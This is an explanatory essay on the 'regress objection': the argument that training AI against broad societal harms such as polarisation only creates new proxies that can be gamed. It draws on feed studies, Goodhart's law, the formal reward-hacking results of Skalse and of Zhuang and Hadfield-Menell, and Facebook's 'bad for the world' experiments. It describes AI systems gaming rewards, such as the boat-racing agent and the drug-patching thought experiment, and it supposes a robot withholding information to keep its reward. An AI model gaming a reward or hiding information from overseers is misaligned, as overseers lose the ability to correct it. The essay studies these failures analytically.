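# The regress objection to training AI against broad societal harms

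## Proxies, gaming and the proposal to train against broad harms

The regress objection is an argument in AI safety about the limits of training AI systems to avoid harming society. AI systems learn by raising a score, and they sometimes raise it in ways that nobody wanted. One proposed remedy is to score a system on broad harms as well, such as polarisation or social fragmentation, and to train it to keep those scores low. According to the objection, any measure of polarisation precise enough to train on can be gamed just as the original score was, so the problem recurs one level up.

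### A news feed trained on engagement

Suppose a company runs a news feed with the goal of showing people news they find worth reading. Server logs don't record whether readers found an item worthwhile, so the company uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The usual proxy is engagement, measured by clicks, replies, reposts and time spent on an item. A ranking system learns to predict which items will draw the most engagement from each reader and puts those at the top. Similarly, a language model can draft posts from news articles, and training reinforces whatever habits produced the drafts that an audience preferred.

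Both systems search for whatever scores well, and optimisation pressure is how hard they search. Picking the best of ten items applies very little pressure compared with picking from millions with a model that the company retrains on fresh clicks.

But people also engage with things that make them angry, so a feed can raise its score by stirring up quarrels, which does nothing for the goal. This is gaming, which means improving the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, intentionally or not.

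Real feeds do this. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. They mixed these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed and asked the person to rate them all. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked. This last finding is why the result counts as gaming, since if people had said they wanted the angry tweets, engagement would have been a fair proxy for their wishes, whatever its other faults.

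Later work on the same platform, now called X, points the same way. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), researchers surveyed 715 users on a standard list of 19 values and found that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Replies seem to be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the study's first author said in 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that there was some evidence the algorithm learns more from them than from more common signals, and people often reply to what annoys them.

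Independent researchers cannot fully control the algorithms of platforms such as X, so a team from Northwestern and Chicago built feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network with an open design. They randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to different feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the vote and nearly 80% after it, compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first.

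There is less evidence on writing, and it is more mixed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write social media posts from news articles. Another model, playing an audience of 20 personas, chose between pairs of posts, and El and Zou trained the two models on the winning posts. Under one training method, the share of the Qwen model's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, the paper's headline increase of 188.6%. But under the same method, the Llama model's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. On the paper's other measures, such as misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist rhetoric in campaign messages, both models got worse. So training on approval often makes some behavior worse, but it is hard to predict which.

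### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this problem long before AI was trained to run news feeds. Central banks could not set inflation directly, so in the early 1970s they began trying to control it by targeting the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any stable statistical pattern will tend to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes".

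In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The version most people now know is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view from studying social programmes. His law, usually cited to a 1979 paper, holds that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a schools experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to the test.

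Goodhart's law covers several different failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four. On the news feed they look like this:

- Regressional: the items with the most engagement owe their rank partly to their value and partly to whatever else draws clicks, so they are worth less than their scores suggest.
- Extremal: among ordinary items the more popular ones may well be the better ones, but a strong search reaches items unlike any of those, where the highest scores go to outrage.
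- Causal: the company puts a reply box under every headline, replies go up, and readers value the news no more than before.
- Adversarial: publishers who want traffic work out what the ranking system rewards and write provocative headlines to suit it.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind unavoidable for any inexact measure. In their model, an item's measured score *M* is its true value *G* plus noise, so choosing items with a high *M* selects for high noise as well as high value. If value and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an item that scores four points above average has an expected true value only two points above average. The item is still likely to be better than average, and a higher score still means a higher expected value. Under the other three kinds, more optimisation can produce a worse outcome for the goal than less would have.

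Not every proxy fails, and Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent efforts to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy helps an unknown goal from those where it does harm.

### Patching, and why it disappoints

The obvious response to gaming is patching, which means forbidding each trick when it turns up. Suppose the company finds that its feed is full of slurs and penalises them. The next top posts express the same contempt in clean language. The company then penalises insults, and the feed fills with accurate but carefully chosen stories about crimes by supporters of the other party.

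Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, named this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, explains it with a thought experiment about an AI that aims to make humans happy. As the AI grows more capable, it discovers that it could give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for giving heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They then penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and the AI plans to research a drug not on the list. After further patches, it considers paying humans to hand out the heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily.

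In each round *i*, the system maximises a score *U<sub>i</sub>* and settles on a best option *X<sub>i</sub>* that people dislike. They add a penalty *P<sub>i</sub>* to exclude it, which gives a new score *U<sub>i+1</sub>*. The system then behaves acceptably until its range of options widens. The new best option is very like *X<sub>i</sub>*, with just enough changed to escape *P<sub>i</sub>*, because most options close to *X<sub>i</sub>* share the features that made it score highly.

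The pattern arises only when something is searching for high scores, there are too many options for anyone to list, and the programmers can't state exactly what they value. A ban on the centre square works in noughts and crosses because anyone can check that no other square is equivalent to it. In news writing, by contrast, there are more ways to make one group despise another than anyone could list.

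One possible solution is to make the system learn what the patches have in common. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on an alignment forum, describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, then a blue one after its owner forbids breaking white vases, and so on for other colours. The robot would do better to infer that it should not break any vases. More ambitiously, it might infer from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it should not imprison children. The post leaves open whether that can work.

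One commenter thought the problem artificial, since a child whom a grandparent scolds over a white vase does not conclude that other vases are exempt. But another pointed out that learning systems tend towards the simplest rule that fits their examples, which may be a bad one. If people give reward by pressing a button, for example, the rule "get the button pressed" fits the record of rewards perfectly.

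### Subtracting the harm from the reward

The regress objection targets a proposal to train AI against a harm itself, or a whole class of harms, instead of against a list of tricks. The system then gets no credit for finding an unlisted way to cause the harm.

In practice somebody has to operationalise the harm, that is, turn a concept such as polarisation into a procedure that yields a number. The developers write a description of what they want to avoid. People read a sample of the system's outputs and grade each one against the description. Training uses far more outputs than people can read, so a model usually takes over the grading, either by following the written description directly or by learning to predict the human grades. A model of the second sort is called a reward model. The developers then subtract the grade from the score on which they train the system:

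**reward = usefulness − λ × measured harm**

Usefulness is the score the system earned before, which is engagement for the feed or user ratings for a chatbot. Measured harm is the number the grader gives the output. It is not the same as the actual harm, and the objection starts from that difference. The developers choose the weight λ (lambda), which sets how much usefulness they will give up to avoid one unit of measured harm.

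An example with invented numbers shows the effect of λ when the reward is usefulness minus λ times harm. A furious article about the other party scores 8 for usefulness and 3 for harm, while a calmer article on the same events scores 6 and 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the furious article gets the higher reward, 6.5 to 5.75. The two tie at λ = 0.8, and with λ at 1 the calmer article is ahead, 5.5 to 5. At λ = 20 both rewards are negative, and a harmless weather report beats both articles. So even with a perfect grader, the developers would have to decide how much dullness to accept in return for less harm.

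A commenter on the Arbital entry wrote that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed". A defender of training against broad harms could answer that a penalty on polarisation itself is not ad hoc. It should catch contempt expressed without slurs as well as the slurs themselves, because a competent grader recognises both.

Feeds with a social aim built in already exist, and the early results are decent. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes a trial of alternative feeds for users of Facebook, X and Reddit. One of them promoted posts endorsed by both parties and removed toxic or outrage-inducing ones. The Bluesky experiment also included a feed that showed fewer toxic posts and gave less room to people who post constantly. Northwestern reports that users of this feed saw less toxic and outraged content than users of the engagement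 feed, and that after the election they said they enjoyed the platform more.

This is evidence that ranking a broad class of content lower can help without driving people away. It is weaker evidence about training, because the Bluesky feed reordered posts that people had written for their own reasons, and no system was learning during those eight weeks to write posts that would evade the toxicity score.

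### Diffuse harm

Some harms are easy to grade. One of the posts in El and Zou's experiment inflated the number of deaths in a news story. A grader can compare the post with the article, find the false figure and mark the post down immediately. Polarisation and social fragmentation are diffuse harms, which spread over many people and a long time without any single output visibly causing them. Four features make them hard to grade.

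Broad harms can take years to appear, whereas engagement data arrive within seconds. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed made users see more hostility between the parties but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. The experiment lasted eight weeks, which is too short to tell whether their behaviour would have changed later. Training requires a number for each output immediately, so it cannot be delayed until such effects are known.

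Broad societal harms are aggregate. A society might become polarised if a hundred million readers each thought slightly less of the other party, but not if only one did. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that polarisation emerges only when feeds that predict each individual's behaviour quite accurately operate across a whole population. On that account, a grader could find every post tolerable and still miss the harm.

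Nobody can trace broad societal harms to one output. Readers react to the feed, their reactions become training data, and the new feed changes what they see next, so causes are hard to separate from effects. Lerman cites an experiment called MusicLab, in which people chose among unknown songs that the site ranked by earlier downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical copies of the site because small early differences grew. If a public becomes divided in the same way, there may be no good answer to the question of which post caused it.

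People also dispute what counts as one of these harms and whether a given harm has happened. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave American users either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the algorithmic feed shifted their opinions in a conservative direction, whereas earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. Even if everyone accepted the result from X, a conservative and a progressive might well disagree about whether the shift was a harm. Whoever writes the grader's instructions has to settle that question before there is a number for the formula to subtract.

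## The objection that every measure of a broad harm is another proxy

The regress objection applies to corrected measures as well as to the original. If the company behind the news feed corrects its measure of polarisation, the system can game the corrected measure too.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can observe a broad harm such as polarisation directly.
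2. Training needs a number for each output, so developers have to put something measurable in the harm's place.
3. The number and the harm come apart somewhere. There are ways to lower the number that leave the harm as it was or make it worse.
4. Training searches for whatever lowers the number, so with enough optimisation pressure it will find those ways.
5. Developers can repair the measure when they notice, but the repair gives them another number, which comes apart from the harm somewhere else.

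No single text seems to make this whole argument about social harms, but different writers have argued for each part. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) illustrates the part about observability with predictive policing. Predicting where crime will occur is already a proxy for what the police are supposed to achieve. Nobody can observe future crime, so the models use past arrests as a proxy for it.

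John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, treat the use of proxies as a general feature of systems with goals. They describe a regulator, such as a government or a firm, that rewards others for producing some outcome and typically needs a proxy to decide whom to reward. Oliver Braganza, a coauthor of that paper, explains in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that the proxy seldom matches the goal because decision-makers can't wait for long-term outcomes and lack the resources to collect all the relevant information. A journal, for example, has to accept or reject a study before anyone knows whether it will replicate. The grader of a news feed likewise has to judge it before its long-term effects are known.

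John and colleagues also argue that rewarding a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, explains in a newsletter that there are usually many ways to raise a proxy without serving the goal, and that in practice these tend to be easier than serving it. Its example is Lincoln Electric, which once paid typists a bonus for each keystroke. Some apparently spent their lunch breaks pressing the same key over and over.

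The best-known example of the last step comes from Hanoi in 1902. According to John and colleagues, French officials who feared plague offered a bounty for dead rats. Deliveries of corpses soared, but the number of living rats seemed unchanged. The officials then switched to paying for tails, and people soon saw live rats without tails, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed. Other residents farmed rats for the bounty and released them when the programme ended. The example fits slightly awkwardly, because the officials changed the measure to avoid heaps of corpses, not to stop cheating. But it shows that a second measure of the same goal can be easier to game than the first.

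The philosopher Sven Neth comes closest to making the whole argument in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He presents it as a dilemma in which a description of our values broad enough to be accurate is too complicated to write down and use, while a narrow one that we can write down will eventually fail if we maximise it. He also finds serious problems with changing the proxy over time. But his subject is decision theory, and he does not discuss training a system against polarisation in particular.

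### How strong a conclusion follows

Three different conclusions could follow from these steps:

- No measure is ever final.
- Every measure needs upkeep, meaning that somebody has to keep looking for new tricks and correcting for them.
- A broad measure fares no better than the narrow proxies it replaced.

The objection defeats the proposal to train against broad harms only if broad measures do no better than narrow ones. Nearly every measure is a proxy, and people use them anyway. *Building less-flawed metrics* attributes improvements in business, medicine and education to metrics, along with some highly publicised failures.

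The need for upkeep is more of a nuisance, since the company can't train its system once and then leave it alone. But this objection is about the work involved. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), the researchers who gave the Hanoi example said that pressure on a proxy doesn't necessarily make it useless. They said that managers know the problem well and know they have to stay attentive.

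To show that a broad measure is no better than engagement, a critic would have to show that the feed does as much harm after training on that measure and repair as it did when the company trained it on engagement. The five steps show only that some gap between the number and the harm always remains, not how big it is. The argument as it stands is compatible with both a benign regress, in which each repair leaves less error that matters, and a vicious one, in which each repair leaves the problem as bad as before.

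### A feed with four policies

Suppose, for example, that the company measures affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other political side relative to one's own. Lerman divides it into favouritism towards one's own side and animosity towards the other. The company surveys its users and subtracts each user's rating of the other party from their rating of their own party.

The system can follow one of four policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. If we leave usefulness aside for now, training picks the policy with the lowest measured harm.

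| Policy | True harm | Measured harm | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mediate disputes | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hide political news | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Cool users towards their own side | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Training on the original measure selects the policy that makes users like their own party less. If users start by rating their own party at 5 and the other at −5, the difference is 10. When their rating of their own party drops to −2, the difference drops to 3, but they dislike the other party as much as before. The true harm is still 10, so training has improved only the survey result.

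The company notices this trick and corrects the measure for it. Training then selects hiding political news, which lowers the true harm to 9. The company corrects the measure again, and training selects mediation, with a measured harm of 7 and a true harm of 6. So in this example, the claim that a broad measure does no better than what came before is true until the first correction, barely false after it, and plainly false after the second.

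The regress ends because the list contains only two tricks and the company has dealt with both. A more capable system would keep finding new ones. It might work out which users the company surveys and show calmer posts only to them, which would give a measured harm of 2 and a true harm of 10. Training would select that trick at once, and the company would have to repair the measure again. If the system finds new tricks as fast as the company can repair the measure, the true harm stays near 10 and the regress is vicious. If new tricks arrive slowly, the feed spends most of its time mediating disputes, and the occasional relapse may be tolerable.

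However, a longer list can also help. A more capable system might find a better way to mediate, with a true harm of 3 and a measured harm of 4. A trick only matters if it scores better than the best honest policy, so finding this one would make every trick that scores between 4 and 7 irrelevant. Some repairs also deal with several tricks at once. If the company stopped subtracting and asked users only how they felt about the other party, no policy could score well by making them like their own party less.

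The example makes the company's task easier than it would be in practice, because it includes a column for true harm that a real company doesn't have. If the company couldn't tell that the harm was still 10 after people's feelings towards their own side had cooled, it would never make the first repair.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can optimise a proxy without any risk of making things worse. They compare two reward functions, one for the goal and one for the proxy. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

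***J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) > *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) but *J*<sub>goal</sub>(π′) < *J*<sub>goal</sub>(π)**

Switching from π to π′ improves the proxy but makes the true outcome worse. If no pair of policies has this property, the proxy is unhackable. The company's original measure is hackable, because switching from mediation to hiding the news cuts the measured harm from 7 to 4 but raises the true harm from 6 to 9. After two repairs, the measured harm ranks all four policies in the same order as the true harm, so the measure is unhackable for these four policies.

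The strongest support for the regress objection comes from a result about stochastic policies, which choose among actions at random with certain probabilities. If a system can follow any stochastic policy, an unhackable proxy must be either trivial or equivalent to the goal. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, which leaves little need for a proxy. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The result also holds for any set that contains some policy together with all small variations on its probabilities, so it can't be avoided by considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that are nearly free of randomness.

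The repaired measure, for example, was unhackable on four policies but becomes hackable once the company can mix them. Suppose the company can mediate disputes for 30% of its users and change nothing for the rest, and that harm is averaged across users. The true harm is then 8.8 and the measured harm is 9.1. Hiding political news from everyone gives 9 on both. Switching from partial mediation to hiding news therefore slightly lowers the measured harm but slightly raises the true harm. This happens because the measure puts the harm under full mediation at 7 when it is 6, a small error that did no damage with only the four original policies.

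But the loss here is only 0.2 points, and training would not cause it, since full mediation still has the lowest score. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that later work could ignore small losses, or count a bad pair of policies only in proportion to the chance that training reaches it. Their theorem is therefore good support for the claim that no imperfect measure is final, but it does not estimate how much harm such a measure lets through.

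The outlook is better for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in this case, every goal has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal. Their original condition was that at least two of the policies differ in how often they reach each situation and take each action there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof needs a slightly stronger condition. If each policy's frequencies are plotted as a point, the points must not all lie on one line. This correction is small, but the theorem has a bigger practical limitation. It guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but gives the company no reason to think that its own survey is one. Language models also pick their words at random from a set of probabilities, so the more pessimistic theorem about stochastic policies fits them better.

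A developer might settle for a guarantee that training won't backfire, even if it doesn't promise improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that a repaired reward is unhackable for a set of two policies, the best policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy used for comparison. This means that if the trained system scores higher than the reference on the repaired reward, it can't be worse on the real goal.

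### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

Skalse and colleagues' theorems concern how a proxy ranks policies and don't indicate how bad the result of training could be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how bad it could be using a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but can name only some of them to a robot. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and the robot raises the named ones as far as it can.

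One example is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers train on revenue and engagement quality because diversity is costly to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

For example, suppose the feed starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and about 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8, and that no value can fall below zero. Training raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two. At first the total rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four values equal 5. But training continues past that point and ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at zero, and a total of 14.1.

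This is an instance of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. If optimisation converges, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value, because the robot can raise its score by lowering any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum.

By the same numbers, a feed trained on revenue alone ends at a total of 10. Adding engagement quality raises the total to 14.1, and adding diversity as well raises it to 17.3. The objection is right in the sense that even the broadest of these measures leaves the total below its starting value of 18.8. But each addition reduces the damage, as we would expect if the regress were benign.

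Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem comes closer than any of the other results to showing that a broad measure does no better than a narrow one. It assumes, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under that assumption, any proxy that omits even one attribute eventually leads to a loss as large as you like, if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This applies to a measure that covers 99 of the 100 things we care about as much as to one that covers only one.

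Neth argues that that proviso matters a lot. He considers a world with two features, say happiness *x* and beauty *y*, whose value is *x* + *y* and whose resources limit 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> to at most 20. If we maximise happiness alone and beauty can't fall below zero, the total ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if both features started at 3, but a gain if both started at 2. If beauty could fall to −10 instead, happiness would rise by only about another 0.07 and the total would be about −5.7. How bad the outcome is therefore depends on how far the neglected feature can fall, which the theorem does not determine.

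He also objects that the theorem's main assumption can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail in such a world. He replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance. The condition holds if some feature that the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum, and any possible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. If so, fully maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than we are now.

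Trust between neighbours might be such a feature. Most places have some of it, and it's plausible that no improvement in anything else would make up for losing all of it. If so, a system that optimised a polarisation score to the limit would do net harm if the score ignored trust. This claim is weaker than a prediction of unlimited loss, but more believable. It concerns only the long run, and Neth accepts that optimising a proxy can make things better for a while.

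### Updating the proxy in theory

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also allows the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could do enormous damage to a neglected attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. The person's best move is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from a neglected attribute only what it needs to raise the named ones.

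If resources are used efficiently, the person should name the attributes that currently add the most value for each extra unit of resources. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the system stays close enough to its present state. Once the system has moved some distance, the person works out the list again. In the content feed example, the designers would first train on revenue and engagement, which start low, and stop once both had caught up with diversity and well-being at 5. If the robot can also hold every unnamed attribute constant, and the person always names the most and the least valuable attribute to improve, the process reaches the best possible state.

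So within the model, updating can make the regress benign. The guarantee holds only if the system doesn't move too far between updates, which could be hard to ensure when a company can retrain a feed much faster than it can learn how a population has changed. Neth's main complaint is that to know which attributes to name, the person has to know how much each one adds to the true value at every stage, and people use proxies because they can't measure that.

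He considers a more modest rule: optimise the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better one. This needs only a rough sense of whether life is improving. He points out that even that is often unavailable, because the effects of optimisation may be delayed and other events may have caused a change.

### Why diffuse harms are more exposed

Software tests are a useful comparison because the gap between the test and the goal is real but easy to find. Programmers and AI systems can both game a test, for instance by writing a program that recognises it and returns the expected answer. But a suspicious colleague can run the program on a new input and see it fail within seconds. The failure has one author and one cause, and people seldom disagree about whether the program crashed.

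For polarisation, the equivalent of running the program on a new input is conducting another survey, perhaps months later. If hostility has risen by then, the rise may have nothing to do with the feed. Each repair therefore takes longer and is more likely to correct the wrong thing. In the four-policy example, the regress was vicious because repairs were slow.

Diffuse harms also lack a check that keeps many other proxies close to their goals. John and colleagues hold that a proxy diverges from its goal only when nothing in the system counteracts the pressure, and in the Bonn interview they name competition between firms as one such counterforce. A firm whose performance targets lead it to make unusable products will go out of business. A firm whose feed divides its users faces no such penalty, because the users may well stay and the harm falls on everyone.

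A company that can't wait for the long-term effects of a post has to predict them, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that predictions are open to the same kind of failure as rewards. Suppose a system plans with a model of how its actions change the world, and the model's errors affect which policies look best. If the system can choose from a large enough range of policies, the model will rank some pair of them in the wrong order. The theorem about finite lists doesn't carry over to these models, because the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward don't guarantee a safe imperfect model. So even a company with a perfect definition of polarisation could go wrong by training on a forecast of it.

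### Whether a broad measure costs more to game

The main counterargument is that a broad measure may be harder to game. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If its owner rewards it only for the attic, it will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning both the other rooms, which is a mistake. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though it still omits the kitchen. Their rule of thumb is roughly that omissions are safe when everything left out, combined, matters no more than any single thing included.

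This favours broad measures, because they leave less out. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, although they add that this may be too hard. But the rule is less reassuring for diffuse harms, because the effects a grader misses there are likely to be small ones in the thousands, which together could easily outweigh any single item on its list.

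Training also rewards usefulness, so a trick that lowers measured harm can still lose if it makes the system less useful. In the four-policy example, suppose that hiding political news and cooling users towards their own side both drive readers away. Let usefulness be 10 for no change, 9 for mediation, 5 for hiding news and 4 for cooling users. With the unrepaired measure and a penalty weight λ of 1, mediation earns a reward of 2, each of the two tricks earns 1, and no change earns 0. Training picks mediation even though both tricks have lower measured harm, because the usefulness they lose outweighs that reduction.

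The same happens for any λ between about 0.33 and 1.25. Below that range the penalty is too small to change anything, and above it the easiest way to get a high reward is to make users feel less warmly towards their own side. So a company that responds to bad results by raising the penalty could cause the gaming it is trying to prevent.

A broad measure helps if it widens that range. A trick that has to improve survey results, reduce hostile replies and get past a human reader will usually reduce usefulness more than one that only has to improve survey results. A broad measure won't help if all three checks share a blind spot, a point Neth makes about sets of proxies in general. Another reason for doubt, from the Center for AI Safety's summary, is that more complex systems offer more ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. None of these formal results determines which effect is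 larger for polarisation. The answer could also change over time, because a more capable system may find tricks that reduce engagement less than earlier ones did.

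## Leaving the harm to open-ended human judgment

The company behind the news feed could also stop trying to define polarisation. Instead of correcting its survey formula again, it could show people posts from the feed, either one at a time or a week's worth together, and ask whether the posts set people against each other.

In the four-policy example, the survey formula did not detect the trick of making users like their own party less. But a person who read a week of posts running down both parties would probably notice that the posts had not reconciled anyone. A human judge can condemn a trick that nobody foresaw and that a formula was therefore not built to penalise.

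### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice. They can set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, or they can require people to drive with reasonable care and let courts decide what that means in each case. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty of care a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and courts decide what a standard requires afterwards.

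Because lawmakers write rules in advance, rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should. A speed limit can forbid driving 55 on an empty road at dawn but allow 45 in thick fog. A court that applies a standard can get both cases right, but it has to decide each case separately, and until it does, drivers have to guess what is allowed.

Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Rules and standards can each be simple or complex. A penalty on polarisation is a rule once the company has settled how to calculate it, even though "polarisation" is a broad enough word to make it sound like a standard. A corrected survey formula is also a rule, however many corrections it contains. A standard requires someone to look at what the feed did and decide only then.

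### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reaches a similar position from the economics of contracts. An ideal contract would state what an agent gets for every action in every possible situation. In practice, nobody can write one because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. In the paper's example, a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

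Incomplete contracts still work because law and shared culture supply the missing terms. The parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting an adjudicator with better information to fill it later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards for AI systems have the same gaps, and they call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. A human player would have understood from the word "race" that finishing mattered. They propose research on AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on law and social norms. An instruction to show people worthwhile news would then carry an unwritten term not to turn them against their neighbours, which human judges could enforce.

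They also give a reason for caution about relying on judges. When the stated reward differs from what people value, the system and the people are in a strategic game in which each may gain at the other's expense. They suggest that a robot that predicts people will rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the current one. A judge who decides after the fact needs good evidence, and some of that evidence may come from the system being judged.

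### How the number comes back

The reply runs into trouble when the company tries to train on what the judges think. Because training needs a number for every output, the company has to turn open-ended judgment into a procedure:

1. It chooses the judges, for example its own users or a paid panel.
2. It words the question. A judge might well call a report on a strike divisive but not bad for society.
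3. It picks a sample of posts for them to judge.
4. It decides how to combine their votes.
5. It trains a reward model to predict the combined vote on posts that no judge has seen.
6. It trains the feed to lower the predicted harm.

Suppose the company draws its judges from its own users, 70% of whom support party A and 30% party B, and each judge condemns only posts that sneer at their own side. If the harm score is the share of judges who condemn a post, an attack on party A scores 0.7 and an equally nasty attack on party B scores 0.3. Replacing attacks on A with attacks on B can then more than halve the feed's measured harm while leaving it as contemptuous as before, even though every judge answers honestly.

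The company could count each party's votes separately and use the higher share. Both attacks would then score 1, which would close the loophole. But an accurate report of a politician's conviction would also score 1 if that politician's supporters all resented it, and the feed would learn to leave such reports out.

By the time training starts, the company has fixed all of these choices. In Kaplow's terms, it has turned the standard back into a rule, which nobody can read because it consists of the reward model's learned parameters. A motorist subject to a standard also tries to predict how a court would rule, but he makes only a few such predictions a day. Training tests an enormous number of posts against the reward model's predicted verdict and reinforces those that pass.

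So the objection's five steps apply again, with the predicted vote as the proxy. This proxy can fail because the reward model predicts the judges' votes badly or because the judges are wrong about the harm.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook tried something close to this procedure in 2020, but used the predicted votes to rank posts that people had already written. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described the effort in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, drawing partly on an internal summary of the results. Facebook had surveyed users about which posts in their feeds they thought were good for the world and which were bad. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people, which alarmed some employees.

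A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and the news feed showed those posts less prominently. The team called the experiments "P(Bad for the World)". In early tests, the change made objectionable posts less visible. It also reduced sessions, the company's term for the number of times people open Facebook, which executives watch closely. The internal summary described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

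In a second experiment, the team demoted more posts but demoted each one less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this weaker version. A spokesman told the Times that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the paper's sources had no authority over such decisions.

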